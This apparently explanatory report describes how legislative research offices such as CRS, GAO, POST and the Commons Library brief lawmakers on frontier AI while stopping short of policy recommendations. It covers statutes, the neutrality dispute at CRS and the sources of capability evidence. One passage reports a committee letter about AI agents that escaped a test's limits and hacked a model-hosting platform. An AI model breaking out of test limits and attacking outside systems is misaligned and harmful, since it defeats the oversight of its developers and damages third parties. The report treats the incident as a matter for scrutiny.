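# How legislative support offices monitor frontier AI without giving policy advice

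## What legislative support offices do and why frontier AI is hard for them

Legislative support offices are permanent, non-partisan bodies that supply research to a legislature. Their staff write briefings, answer questions and arrange contact with outside experts for members of every party. A government has ministries full of specialists, while an ordinary member has a few assistants and many votes to cast. In *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* (2026), Oliver Bennett, who heads that British office, gives correcting this imbalance as one reason members need their own research. These offices now also have to explain frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

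Most of the offices will explain what a law might do without saying whether to pass it. They differ in how far they may go toward recommending a policy, and in their size, audience and overseers.

### The offices

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, works only for the United States Congress and serves committees and members of both chambers regardless of party. The Library of Congress' *Fiscal 2027 Budget Justification* (2026) lists 641 funded posts for CRS, of which it used 591 in fiscal 2025. Most of the staff are policy analysts, legislative attorneys and research librarians, according to the director, Karen Donfried, in Federal News Network's *After serving in the State Department, she returns to the congressional branch*. The Librarian of Congress appoints the director with advice from a joint committee of the two chambers, according to Ballotpedia's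 *Congressional Research Service*. The Committee on House Administration holds hearings on the service's work.

Much of that work never becomes public. CRS publishes reports on a congressional website but also writes confidential memoranda for single offices. "No one is ever going to know what any of you asked CRS," Donfried promised members in June 2026, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*. In fiscal 2024, CRS counted about 1,000 new reports and 75,000 custom responses to congressional offices, according to *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem* in First Branch Forecast, a newsletter on Congress.

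The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is much bigger and has a different core job, auditing the federal government for Congress. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, its acting head, Orice Williams Brown (2026), put the workforce at 3,353 full-time equivalents for fiscal 2026 and requested funding for 3,210 the next year. Only a small share of them work on technology. GAO's science team had 49 people in 2019 and a projected 175 in 2025, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). Requests from Congress and legally required work take up at least 95 percent of GAO's resources, but GAO stresses that Congress does not tell its auditors how to do their work or what to conclude. The head of GAO serves for 15 years. By statute, a ten-member commission first recommends at least three candidates to the president, but WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'* reports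 that this did not happen for the current nominee.

GAO's audits make recommendations, sometimes to Congress itself. For example, GAO advised Congress to amend the Social Security Act to give the Treasury access to the full federal list of deaths, so that it could stop payments to people who had died, and Congress did so. GAO's technology assessments don't make recommendations. Its assessment of the use of AI to forecast storms, floods and wildfires offered five policy options, such as closing gaps in the data that make forecasts less accurate in rural areas, and left readers to choose among them.

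The Office of Technology Assessment, a congressional agency separate from GAO, pioneered the technology assessment. Congress stopped funding the office in fiscal 1996, and GAO took up the practice in 2002. According to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a survey by the network of European technology assessment offices, a delegation from the British Parliament visited the American office in the 1980s, and the visit gave new force to a debate that led to the founding of the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) in 1989. POST spent its first three years as a charity outside Parliament, funded by learned societies and scientific foundations, before the two Houses took over its funding.

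POST is tiny by American standards. Bennett counts 13 permanent staff, eight of them on research, plus roughly 30 doctoral students a year who come for three months each (about seven or eight at any one time). They produce about 30 major briefings a year. POST's *What we do* describes a service for members of both Houses on subjects where the evidence is emerging or particularly complex. A board of members drawn from both Houses in proportion to party strength meets roughly every quarter with outside scientists to advise on topics, while POST is managed through the House of Commons administration. POST publishes its briefings, which contain no conclusions or recommendations of its own, and answers follow-up questions in confidence.

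The House of Commons Library belongs to the same part of the Commons administration as POST and handles the faster work. Its staff prepare briefings for debates, support the scrutiny of bills, help members with constituents' problems and answer thousands of confidential questions a year. Members can ask the Library to explain a clause in a bill within days, but if they want a review of the research on a new technology, they suggest it to POST and wait longer.

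Legislative support offices in mainland Europe are organized in different ways. The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) is a department of the European Parliament's administration and publishes most of what it writes. It also manages projects for the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA), a group of members of the Parliament who choose the subjects. Outside researchers write many of STOA's studies. In Germany, an institute at a university in Karlsruhe runs the Bundestag's Office of Technology Assessment (TAB) under contract, and the Bundestag's research committee decides what TAB studies. In France, OPECST, the parliament's office for evaluating scientific and technological choices, consists of 18 deputies and 18 senators, who conduct the inquiries themselves with help from staff. Because elected politicians put their names to OPECST's reports, it is unsurprising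 when a report makes recommendations.

The table below sorts the offices by what they may say. In this report, a policy option is a possible course of action that an office describes, with its expected effects and drawbacks, but does not endorse. An office makes a recommendation when it says that someone should take a particular course. GAO has two rows because it makes recommendations in one of its two kinds of report and presents policy options in the other.

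| What it may say | Office | Whom it serves | Who oversees it | Public or confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | POST | Both Houses of the UK Parliament | Commons administration, with a cross-party advisory board | Briefings public, answers confidential |
| Information only | House of Commons Library | Members of the Commons and their staff | Commons administration | Briefings public, answers confidential |
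| Information only | EPRS (briefings) | European Parliament | The Parliament's administration | Mostly public |
| Policy options | CRS | US Congress | Library of Congress and congressional committees | Reports public, memoranda confidential |
| Policy options | GAO (technology assessments) | US Congress | Congress | Public |
| Policy options | STOA | European Parliament | A panel of members | Public |
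| Policy options | TAB | German Bundestag | The research committee | Public |
| Recommendations | GAO (audits) | US Congress and federal agencies | Congress | Mostly public |
| Recommendations | OPECST | Both chambers of the French parliament | Its own 36 members | Public |

The boundaries between these categories are less sharp than a table can show. Some POST briefings end with a list of "policy considerations", the main factors a member may want to weigh, which can closely resemble a set of options. CRS analysts set out the effects of proposals that members have already made, so the options in a CRS report are often existing bills. The rules that keep each office in its category come partly from statute and partly from editorial habit.

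### Bodies that do a different job

Select committees, like the offices, gather evidence and publish reports on technology, but their members are politicians. A committee runs an inquiry, reaches conclusions and makes recommendations, and the British government has to respond to them. Committees are also among POST's main users, and take facts and figures from its briefings as part of the evidence for their recommendations. A finding that POST published without advice can therefore appear later in a committee's report as a reason to act.

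All-party groups in the British Parliament have much less standing. They are informal groups of members from different parties who share an interest, such as AI. They have no official powers, and outside organisations often supply their secretariat. An all-party group's report on AI may be good, but it goes through none of the checks that a Library or POST briefing does.

The UK AI Security Institute is a research body within a government department. Its technical staff test AI models themselves, which none of the offices in the table does as its main business. Its findings matter a great deal to a parliamentary researcher, but they come from a part of the government, and Parliament's job is to scrutinise the government.

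### Four terms

*Frontier AI* refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change as more capable ones are built. A briefing on frontier AI from two years ago is therefore about different systems from one written today, even if the title is the same. A program that only filters spam is not frontier AI, however well it does so, because it is not general-purpose.

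A *capability* is what an AI system can be shown to do under stated test conditions. It does not predict what people will use the system for or measure the harm it will do. Similarly, passing a driving test shows that a candidate could park and turn on that day, in that car, with an examiner present, but not how they drive on ice at night or whether they usually signal.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks that people use to score and compare AI systems, much as a school compares pupils by giving them all the same exam. The comparison is fair only while the questions stay secret, because a high mark is no longer reliable evidence of ability if some pupils have already seen them.

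A *capability jump* is a rise in measured capability that is larger than the earlier trend predicts, even allowing for its uncertainty. Suppose a child has grown about six centimetres a year, give or take one. Seven centimetres this year would be a personal record but within the expected range. Twelve would be far outside it, and the parents would check the measurement and then perhaps see a doctor. AI companies often announce records, and most of them are within the expected range too. To call a result a jump, an office needs to know the earlier trend and its margin of error, and to have some confidence in the measurement.

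### Why frontier AI is hard to brief on

The facts that a briefing on frontier AI has to get right change within months. A POST briefing usually takes three to six months. Formal production takes 13 weeks, with a first draft due by week eight and ten working days for outside reviewers. That is fast for most topics, but an AI company can replace its best model between first draft and publication, so that the briefing describes a system no longer at the frontier. Even GAO's two-page technology summaries take three months, so writing less does not solve the problem.

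CRS ran into the same trouble as a user of AI. Over two years, its staff tried six models on about 1,000 bills, and less than 3 percent of the summaries met the service's standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, as Donfried told a House committee in June 2026, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). This is useful evidence because CRS staff write bill summaries for a living and can judge their quality. But a single figure for two years of testing cannot show whether the last model did better than the first, so members learned less about the models available when they heard it than about how AI had performed on this demanding task over the whole period.

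Frontier AI is also hard for legislative support offices because companies hold much of the best evidence. POST can brief on almost anything with 13 staff because it works with outside academics, which Bennett explains is why the office does not need deep technical knowledge in-house. On many subjects, those academics can do the research themselves. But AI companies can test a model before its release, know what they trained it on, and see how customers use it, whereas a university researcher typically gets the version on sale.

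A POST fellow has time for at most 15 interviews and may have to use some of them on the firms whose products the briefing describes. POST also sends the draft for review to any contributor it mentions by name or institution. It asks reviewers to comment only on impartiality, accuracy and focus, which is a reasonable guard against lobbying but doesn't help POST find test results that a company never mentioned. CRS is also a prospective customer of the industry. It plans to test five commercial AI products, including ChatGPT and Claude, in fiscal 2027 while continuing to brief Congress about the companies that sell them.

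Even an office with perfect, current evidence would have to decide how to present it. Suppose a briefing says, "The newest models find security flaws in software faster than most professionals." A member who wants the state to license AI developers will read that out in the chamber. If the briefing adds that defenders can use the same skill to repair the flaws first, the passage suits a member who opposes licences. Both statements may be true, and some members will care which comes first. Leaving the topic out would be worse, since members probably wanted to know about it.

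An office can become part of a political argument even when it sticks to facts. Three members cited POST's research in one 2025 debate on AI in schools, and select committees sometimes quote POST in their recommendations to strengthen their case to the government, which is how the research is meant to be used. On an old subject such as road safety, the parties agree that there is a danger and argue about the remedy, so an office can describe the danger without taking a side. But much of the disagreement about frontier AI is over how large the danger is, so many members will hear any estimate of it as an argument for or against a law.

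## Where analysis ends and policy advice begins

An analyst who writes that a company tested its AI model before release is describing what the company did. If she adds that the tests were too weak to support the company's claims, she is judging the evidence. If she then says that the law should require better tests, she is giving policy advice. CRS, POST and the House of Commons Library all publish descriptions and refrain from giving advice. Judging the evidence causes more disagreement, and people at CRS and its predecessor have argued about it since at least 1945.

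### What Congress asked of CRS

Section 166 of Title 2 of the U.S. Code sets out CRS's duties. Congress passed the original version in 1946 and expanded it in 1970, when it also gave the service its present name. The section requires CRS to perform all its duties "without partisan bias". The most demanding duty is to "advise and assist" committees, on request, in analysing and evaluating legislative proposals. This is meant to help committees in "determining the advisability of enacting" the proposals, estimating their probable results, and evaluating other ways to get those results.

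The section includes the verb "advise", and it neither forbids CRS to recommend a bill nor directs it to. The committee determines whether a bill is advisable and CRS helps, much as a surveyor helps someone decide whether to buy a house by reporting damp in the cellar, without recommending for or against the purchase. First Branch Forecast describes CRS's specialists as having the power to determine advisability themselves, which goes further than the text does.

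"Without partisan bias" is also a narrower condition than it may sound. It bars analysts from favouring a party, but not from reaching a conclusion that one party dislikes. In *Oversight of the Congressional Research Service*, Louis Fisher (2019), for many years the service's specialist on the separation of powers, recalled an example from 1985. He had just told a House committee that part of a budget bill was unconstitutional, and a Republican member, Thomas Kindness, suggested that he had written his testimony to satisfy the chairman. Fisher replied, "Had you made the request, Mr. Kindness, the result would have been the same."

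CRS has more room to evaluate when a committee asks than when it writes unprompted. On its own initiative, it may collect, classify and analyse data "having a bearing on legislation", which is a more limited task than helping a committee decide whether a bill is a good idea. A confidential analysis for a committee drafting an AI bill can therefore go further than a public report on the same subject, at least as the law is written. At the start of each Congress, CRS must also give every committee a list of subjects the committee "might profitably analyze in depth". This list is a kind of advice, but it covers which subjects to study rather than which policies to adopt.

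Section 166 also requires the Librarian of Congress to grant CRS "complete research independence". It doesn't require members of Congress to respect that independence, or CRS managers to extend it to their analysts. Most of the later disputes were between analysts and managers.

The ban on recommendations comes from the Congressional Research Service (CRS) itself. In a June 2006 report, the Congressional Research Service (2006) wrote, "CRS makes no legislative or other policy recommendations to Congress." The wording had changed twenty years later, when CRS analyst Joseph Jaroscak (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Examining Local Needs in Disaster Recovery*, "CRS takes no position on the desirability of any specific policy." He added that he meant any arguments in his testimony to inform Congress and not to advocate an outcome.

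The newer wording is a bit broader because it also covers an analyst who writes "this would be a good law." She has not quite recommended anything, but she has taken a position on whether the law is desirable. Neither version stops her from taking a position on the facts. On the public pages where it lists its values and describes its work, the Congressional Research Service promises to be objective and nonpartisan, to examine all sides of an issue and to present the impact of policy alternatives, but it does not mention a ban. The ban looks like a house rule that managers restate as needed, so they can also read it strictly or loosely without asking Congress.

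### What the British offices promise

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) and the House of Commons Library each promise impartial work in their own *Editorial policy*, but neither defines "impartial". Both say that evidence informs what they publish, and both often include a variety of views, which they present as other people's. The Library links this practice to politically controversial topics. POST sets no such limit, so a POST briefing might well give several views on a purely technical question, such as whether a benchmark measures what its designers say it does.

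Neither policy explicitly bans recommendations, so authors again avoid them by custom. Custom also has to settle whether an author who has collected a variety of views should only list them or also explain which ones rest on better evidence. Neither policy forbids such an explanation.

The two offices are much clearer about who decides what a paper says. At POST, the authors and the head of the office choose what to include and omit. They also choose the topics, sometimes after consulting parliamentary colleagues and the board. At the Library, the authors and the Director of Research control the content. Formally, then, no minister, member or company can require either office to include a sentence. Both offices let staff use AI tools to find information or refine drafts, but people make the editorial choices.

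POST also warns that its briefings may not reflect the views of contributors or reviewers. But it says its interviews help it to "balance the interests of different stakeholders", which does not fit easily with weighing evidence. An author could balance a developer's interests against a campaign group's and still misreport the test results.

### A ladder of statements

Following one invented example through every kind of statement an analyst might make helps show where each office stops. Suppose a company is about to release a new model and announces that the model cannot break into a power plant's control systems, because it failed in all 40 attempts on a simulated plant. No law required this test, and members are debating whether one should.

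| Kind of statement | Example | Who usually stops here |
|---|---|---|
| Describe | "The company reports that its model failed in all 40 attempts. No law required the test." | An office that follows neutrality in the strictest sense |
| Judge the evidence | "Forty failures do not show that the model cannot do it." | POST and the Commons Library, often by citing outside experts |
| Predict consequences | "A duty to test would delay some releases and reveal some dangerous capabilities earlier." | No office as a rule, though Library briefings explain what a bill's clauses would do |
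| Compare options | "Tests by the company would be cheaper. Tests by an outside body would be harder to tilt." | CRS, GAO in its technology assessments, STOA and TAB |
| Recommend | "The law should require outside testing before release." | GAO in its audits, OPECST, select committees |

Even the description involves a choice, since some members will hear "No law required the test" as a complaint. But the statement is true and relevant, and anyone can check it.

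Judging the evidence in this case takes some expertise but no politics. If the model really succeeded in 7 percent of its attempts, the chance of 40 failures in a row would be 0.93 to the 40th power, or about 5 percent. That is unlikely but possible, so the company's test can't rule out a success rate of several percent. At that rate, an attacker who tried a hundred times would expect to get in several times. The test shows that the model usually fails, but it doesn't support the company's claim that the model can't succeed. An analyst should also state that this calculation assumes the attempts are independent and the simulated plant resembles a real one.

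Predictions about a proposed law are uncertain because they depend on how people will respond to it. Companies might test more carefully, release their models abroad first, or learn to pass the required test and neglect everything outside it. An honest analyst would give her reasons and say which parts she is least sure of. She still isn't telling members how to vote, because one may accept a month's delay in a model's release that another finds outrageous.

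Jaroscak's testimony on federal grants for rebuilding after disasters is a good recent model for comparing options, though its subject is far from AI. He compared two ways to design the grants without choosing between them. Block grants might let local governments adjust as needs change, but could make it harder to monitor the money and prevent fraud. Approving each project separately would bring more built-in controls but less flexibility. He also told the subcommittee, without endorsing the recommendation, that GAO and the housing department's inspector general had called for Congress to give the programme a permanent legal basis, and he listed bills that would do this or something similar.

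An analyst could treat pre-release testing the same way. She would compare testing by the company with testing by an outside body, give the likely benefits and drawbacks of each, and note who has called for each, without recommending either.

There is one kind of sentence that I would expect to cause disagreement even among careful analysts, and it begins with "if".

An analyst might write, "If Parliament wants an independent check on what companies claim, tests by the companies alone will not provide one." This is a prediction, but it sounds a lot like advice. The CRS statute allows for such statements, since Congress asked for help in evaluating different methods of reaching a given result, and a committee that has chosen its goal presumably wants to know which methods will achieve it. They become a problem when members don't share a goal. Another member may mainly want new models to reach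 hospitals and small firms quickly, and every week of testing delays that. An analyst who addresses only the goal of independent checks has more or less picked the answer, so she should also explain how testing would affect the goal of quick access.

### The dispute over neutrality

The words *objectivity* and *neutrality* come up constantly in the argument at CRS. Objectivity means reaching the conclusion the evidence supports, whichever side it favours. Neutrality means not favouring any side, which on a strict reading includes not saying which side has the better evidence. An objective analyst could say that 40 failures don't prove the company's claim, while a strictly neutral one could report only that the company makes the claim and that others doubt it.

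The argument goes back to at least 1945, when Ernest Griffith, director of the Legislative Reference Service (now CRS), asked Congress for money to hire senior specialists. According to Fisher, who quotes the hearing, Griffith said the specialists would not give advice. They would write studies "without bias and without recommendations", and would set out several alternative recommendations if asked. Luther Evans, the Chief Assistant Librarian, disagreed. He said the specialists would offer counsel and expert opinions, which he compared to a physician's diagnosis. Griffith then accepted that a specialist could say, "In my opinion, it would be thus and so," and give reasons.

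Fisher takes this as support for his side, and on opinions it is. But diagnosing a problem is different from prescribing a treatment, since a doctor can tell a patient that his knee is badly worn and leave him to decide whether to have surgery. Griffith conceded that experts could state opinions, but nothing in the passages Fisher quotes shows him conceding that they could make recommendations. The two men seem to have ended up roughly where CRS says it is now.

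The quarrel resumed in the winter of 2003–04, after Fisher published a journal article criticising both Congress and the president over the decision to go to war in Iraq. A *Washington Post* column cited the article, and the chairman of the House International Relations Committee wrote to the newspaper to object. The chairman's staff told Fisher that their complaint was about the column, not his article. CRS's managers still held two long meetings with him. At the first, a legal adviser said that he had violated the service's policy of "neutrality". Fisher says that in 33 years there he had never heard the word applied to CRS policy.

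On 23 January 2004 the director, Daniel Mulhollan, admonished Fisher in a memo and issued a statement to staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *More Turmoil at the Congressional Research Service* quotes his main concern in the statement, that the service might suffer from "even the appearance that we have our own agenda as an agency". Mulhollan wrote that members might come to see an analyst as too set in his views to trust, or that an analyst's reputation for taking one side might make the whole of CRS "suspect" to the other. His concern was more about trust than truth, since an analyst could be completely right and still do this damage. A service that works for both parties does have a problem if one of them stops using it.

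Fisher answered eight days later. He wrote that nobody disputed that the work had to be nonpartisan, but that an emphasis on neutrality, balance and even-handedness left "little room for careful, expert analysis". He added that members who wanted more than background would go elsewhere.

Fisher's best evidence is a case from 1992, when Senator Robert Byrd asked him to check a GAO estimate. GAO had estimated that a presidential power to strike single items from spending bills could have saved up to $70 billion over six years. Using GAO's own data, Fisher calculated savings of $2–3 billion at most, and the head of GAO then conceded that the real savings could have been "close to zero". An analyst who only compiled views neutrally would have given Byrd the $70 billion estimate and noted that some people disagreed with it.

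But some of what Fisher did is much harder to fit under today's wording. He testified eleven times against proposals to give the president this power. In the 1970s he sat beside Senator Sam Ervin as the senator went through amendments to a bill to stop presidents from refusing to spend money, and told him which ones strengthened or weakened congressional control. The advice to Ervin is a good example of an "if", because the senator had picked the goal. Some of the testimony was a legal judgement, and the Supreme Court later struck down a law of the kind he opposed. Still, testifying against a policy eleven times is hard to reconcile with taking no position on it. One can agree with Fisher that analysts should reach conclusions and still think he sometimes went further than that.

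The dispute resumed in January 2018 with a memorandum to the leaders of CRS and the Library of Congress. According to E&E News, the signatories were Alexandra Wyatt, a serving CRS attorney, and a handful of former analysts. The R Street Institute's *The struggle between objectivity vs. neutrality continues at the Congressional Research Service* quotes their complaint that on some controversial topics CRS acted as a "neutral compiler of facts and opinions" and did little to appraise the credibility of what it compiled. The signatories also argued that this caution could backfire, because avoiding a conclusion can look partisan too.

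Stephen Dagadakis, who ran the service's communications office, responded for management. He told E&E News that expert judgements about a policy's likely consequences are different from advocating the policy, and that CRS offers only the judgements. This distinction is sensible, and it gives the critics most of what they wanted. Predicting what a policy will do requires deciding which evidence to believe, so an office that permits predictions must also permit judgements of the evidence.

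It is unclear whether managers follow it, and Dagadakis declined to discuss the specific complaints on the record. Wyatt departed from an approved script at a CRS seminar and described the scientific consensus on the risks of climate change and the opposition that denies the science. She then received a memo condemning this. If her account is accurate, CRS punished her for judging evidence, or perhaps for ignoring the script; it is hard to tell which from outside. In 2019 Susan Thaul, the president of the staff union, testified in the Committee on House Administration's *Oversight of the Congressional Research Service* (2020) that managers shied away from controversial but important issues because they feared how some members might react. Her union represented about 500 of some 600 employees, so the concern is harder to attribute to a few unhappy people. CRS had also withdrawn a tax report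 in 2012 after some members objected to its conclusions.

Nearly all of this comes from critics and is several years old. There are signs that the Congressional Research Service has since relaxed its attitude. In its *Majority Questions for the Record* (2023), managers said that they encourage staff to publish privately in academic journals, and that they review such work for objectivity and nonpartisanship only if the employee asks. The work must not create an "actual or apparent" conflict of interest with the employee's duties, and Mulhollan would probably have considered an apparent conflict enough reason to object. The five core values that Donfried, the current director, listed for the Committee on House Administration in June 2026 do not include neutrality.

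### A safety claim under both standards

The case of the company with the 40 failed attempts is a fair test of the two positions. A neutral briefing might read: "The company states that its model cannot carry out such attacks. Some researchers consider the testing inadequate." Both sentences are accurate, but they would read the same if the company had run four tests, or 4,000. By the arithmetic above, 4,000 failures in a row would rule out any success rate much over a tenth of a percent, and the researchers' complaint would be much weaker. The neutral passage doesn't tell a member how strong the evidence is, which is presumably what she opened the briefing to learn.

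Still, there is a respectable case for neutrality. The analyst has seen only what the company published, and the company may have better results that it hasn't released. If she writes that the company's claim is false and an outside laboratory confirms the claim a week later, her office will have taken the losing side in a live political argument. She can avoid this by saying only what she knows, which is that the published tests do not establish the claim. That statement would still be true after the laboratory's finding.

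She would also need to be as strict with the other side. Suppose a campaign group claims that the model can black out a city because it once got into the simulated plant. One success in a simulation doesn't show that the model could defeat the defenders of a real plant, let alone those of a whole city, and she should say that in the briefing too. An office that has treated both claims this way can give Fisher's answer to Kindness when someone accuses it of bias.

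This approach doesn't work for every question. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists told E&E News that climate change was a good test of whether CRS could endorse a scientific consensus. On frontier AI there is often no consensus to endorse. If a member asks how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, the most objective answer may be a range of views with the reasons for each, and then a neutral briefing and an objective one would look much alike. The word "safe" is also difficult, because whether a success rate of a few percent is acceptable depends on how much harm an attack would do and what the model is good for, and that is for members to decide. But an analyst can check the company's actual claim, which was that the model *cannot* break in.

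For narrow claims like this one, objectivity seems clearly the better standard. The British offices can reach the same result indirectly. A POST author could interview a statistician and report her explanation of what 40 failures do and don't show. The judgement would then be the statistician's and not POST's, which gives the office some protection. But it also makes it harder to see the author's own judgement in choosing whom to interview and which answer to print.

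### Passing the question to people who may recommend

Politicians do not have to separate analysis from policy advice. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. Her letter, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), concerned an incident in July in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. She asked what rules there were for reporting such incidents, whether the minister thought them adequate, and how confident the government was that developers' safety evaluations before release were robust enough. She also asked whether voluntary commitments from the companies were still sufficient, or whether the government was considering new legal requirements.

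Staff at POST or the Library could list the existing reporting rules, explain what investigators have established about the incident, and describe how other countries handle pre-release testing. They could not easily say in their own voice whether the rules are "adequate" or the commitments "sufficient", because that judgement depends on how much risk a person is willing to accept. Onwurah is free to make such judgements. In the same letter, she told the minister that the chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, had taken a lobbying role at the AI company Anthropic, and that his plan to keep both jobs "creates a clear conflict of interest". A Library author would have described the two jobs and the rules on conflicts, and probably quoted someone like Onwurah for the view that the jobs conflict.

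Her questions lean towards legislation but do not recommend it. Ten days later, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks...* (September 2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, recommended a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

Once another body has made a recommendation, an office can report it as a fact. The Library could write in a briefing that "The Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for an AI bill" and print the objections next to it, just as Jaroscak told Congress what GAO had recommended. If the Library instead wrote "Parliament needs an AI bill, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights found", it would give almost the same information, but it would also be recommending the bill itself.

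## How offices learn what frontier systems can do

No legislative support office appears to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. CRS tried six models on bill summaries, but only to learn whether AI could help its own staff. GAO comes closest to such testing. It says its Innovation Lab has 15 staff who build data tools and give hands-on help with reports on AI. Analysts at these offices rely on tests that others designed, ran and chose to publish when they write about what a frontier model can do.

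GAO does test other products. For a 2023 audit, it bought 12 prenatal supplements and had an accredited laboratory measure their nutrients. Eleven had more or less of at least one nutrient than the label listed. The audit took less than nine months. GAO could in principle buy access to an AI model and have a laboratory check the developer's claims. But an AI company can test a model with its safeguards off and then sell a version that refuses dangerous requests. If the version on sale refused to write an attack program, GAO would learn something about the safeguards but very little about what the model can do without them.

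### Who produces the evidence

The developer of a new model is best placed to describe it and usually publishes first, in a system card (or model card) that covers the model, the tests the company ran and some of the results. A card is good evidence that the company ran a certain test and got a certain score, but weaker evidence that the test was fair. In its October 2024 report on how companies train and release generative AI, GAO noted that developers may publish benchmark results next to their competitors' to highlight where their own models do better. It also noted that evaluation has no common standards and that test questions can leak into a model's training data.

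A developer can have competing interests in how its model is seen. A company that sells security services gains if its model looks like a skilled hacker, but also if the government thinks the model is safe to release. An analyst should therefore ask which of these interests a result serves. Statements that serve neither deserve more trust. For example, GAO also reports developers' warnings that users should not blindly accept what their models produce.

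Government testing institutes have no model to sell. The UK AI Security Institute tests leading systems before and after release, so it can sometimes establish what a model does before any customer has used it. But it needs the companies' cooperation to see unreleased models, and it works with them to strengthen their safeguards, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) report *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover all the frontier companies. The government could therefore learn a good deal from the tests that does not reach CRS analysts.

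Independent evaluators are non-profit groups and private firms that test models or audit a company's safeguards. Their work can show whether a developer's result holds up when outsiders check it, but how independent they are depends on who pays them and who decides what to publish. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact of 29 September 2026, six companies each agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, citing a White House statement, reports that they have until 31 December to engage one. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the pact sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. According to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*, companies don't have to publish the audit results, so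 by next year an analyst may know who audits each company but not what the auditors found.

Academic papers are usually better at explaining how a test worked, so other people can repeat it. An analyst is also most likely to learn from them that a popular benchmark is faulty, since a researcher can build a career on showing that. But peer review is slow, and the model may be out of date by the time a paper appears. Researchers also benefit from surprising results, because journals and newspapers prefer them.

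Interviews are good for finding what a document leaves out. The developers told GAO that they have teams from several disciplines evaluate a model before release, but an expert said that a company might not do this for all of its models. GAO would have struggled to learn that from a model card. However, GAO doesn't name the expert, so a member reading the report cannot tell whether the expert works for a rival, a university or a campaign group. The analyst who did the interview knows this and has to allow for any bias on the reader's behalf.

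Committee testimony comes from a named witness whom members can question, and knowingly making a false statement to Congress can be a crime. But a witness can be accurate and still leave out a test that went badly. Politicians also choose the witnesses, often with an argument in mind. Testimony about capability rarely includes new measurements, so if an executive tells a committee that her model passed a safety test, the analyst still has to find the test.

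### Two syntheses

With 13 staff, POST can't read every system card. It can save a lot of time by starting from a synthesis by a larger team, and two recent ones stand out.

The UK AI Security Institute published its Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025. It draws on two years of the institute's own tests in areas including cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, and the safeguards that companies put on their models. The report is a good place to look for a trend because it covers models from several companies over that time, which no single developer's system card does.

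The AI Security Institute's Trends Report is a government publication. The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the government will use the findings to inform policy and also wants to highlight the institute's "world-leading technical work". This is not evidence that the results are wrong, but a Library briefing that relied on the Trends Report alone would be using the government's evidence to assess the government's own AI policy. The institute also had to choose which tests to run and which results to publish.

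The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, mainly reviews other people's research. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and several international organisations. It makes no specific policy recommendations, so an analyst in an office with the same rule can summarise a chapter without first removing advice. A sceptical member might point out that Bengio has publicly argued for much stronger safeguards on AI. The analyst can partly answer this by pointing to the wide panel, but a better answer is to use the references to trace any important sentence to the study behind it.

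She should do that anyway, to avoid counting the same test twice. If a briefing cites both an AI Security Institute result and a review that repeats it, two bodies will seem to agree when only one ran the test.

Both syntheses are also too old to cover Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that became known in April 2026 for finding security flaws. The United States issued an executive order on frontier AI that June largely because of the model.

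### What an office can demand

An office that needs more recent or more detailed information than public sources provide has to ask for it, and its legal power to insist is narrow. Section 166 of Title 2 of the U.S. Code allows CRS to request books, records, correspondence and other documents from any federal department or agency, which "shall comply", but only when a committee has authorised CRS to do so and CRS is acting as that committee's agent. An analyst can't use this power to write a report on her own initiative or to answer a single member's question.

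GAO's right of access is much broader. Under Title 31 of the same code, federal agencies must give GAO the information it needs about their work, and GAO can sue an agency that refuses. One exception that could matter for AI is that GAO cannot sue for records of activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

Neither office has a general right to a private developer's records. They cannot make a company hand over unpublished test results, describe its training data, let them use an unreleased model or send an engineer to be interviewed. A federal contract can give GAO access to some of a contractor's records, but a contract to supply a chatbot to a department is unlikely to cover the company's tests of next year's model. A congressional committee can subpoena a company, but it cannot delegate that power to CRS under section 166, which covers only departments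 and agencies. In Britain, select committees can summon witnesses and papers, but POST and the Library rely on people agreeing to talk to them.

Offices can get around this in two ways. If a developer has given its results to a federal agency, GAO or a committee's CRS analyst may be able to get them from the agency, although confidentiality terms may limit what they can publish. CRS can also hire outside experts and research organisations for up to a year without advertising the contract, so it could pay a laboratory to test a publicly sold model and write up the result as its own commissioned study. CRS would face the same difficulty with safeguards as GAO.

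### What eight developers told GAO

GAO's first two reports on generative AI show how much an office can learn from voluntary interviews. GAO interviewed the same eight companies for both: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. It chose them because they were among the leading firms that had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023.

GAO spent almost a year on the first report, which appeared in June 2024 and explains how the technology works and what companies sell. Its main table of capabilities, compiled from public information, shows which of 25 models can turn text into code, images into text and so on. GAO also surveyed possible uses in software, business, education and health care, but said it "did not independently confirm these capabilities" or judge how mature the applications were.

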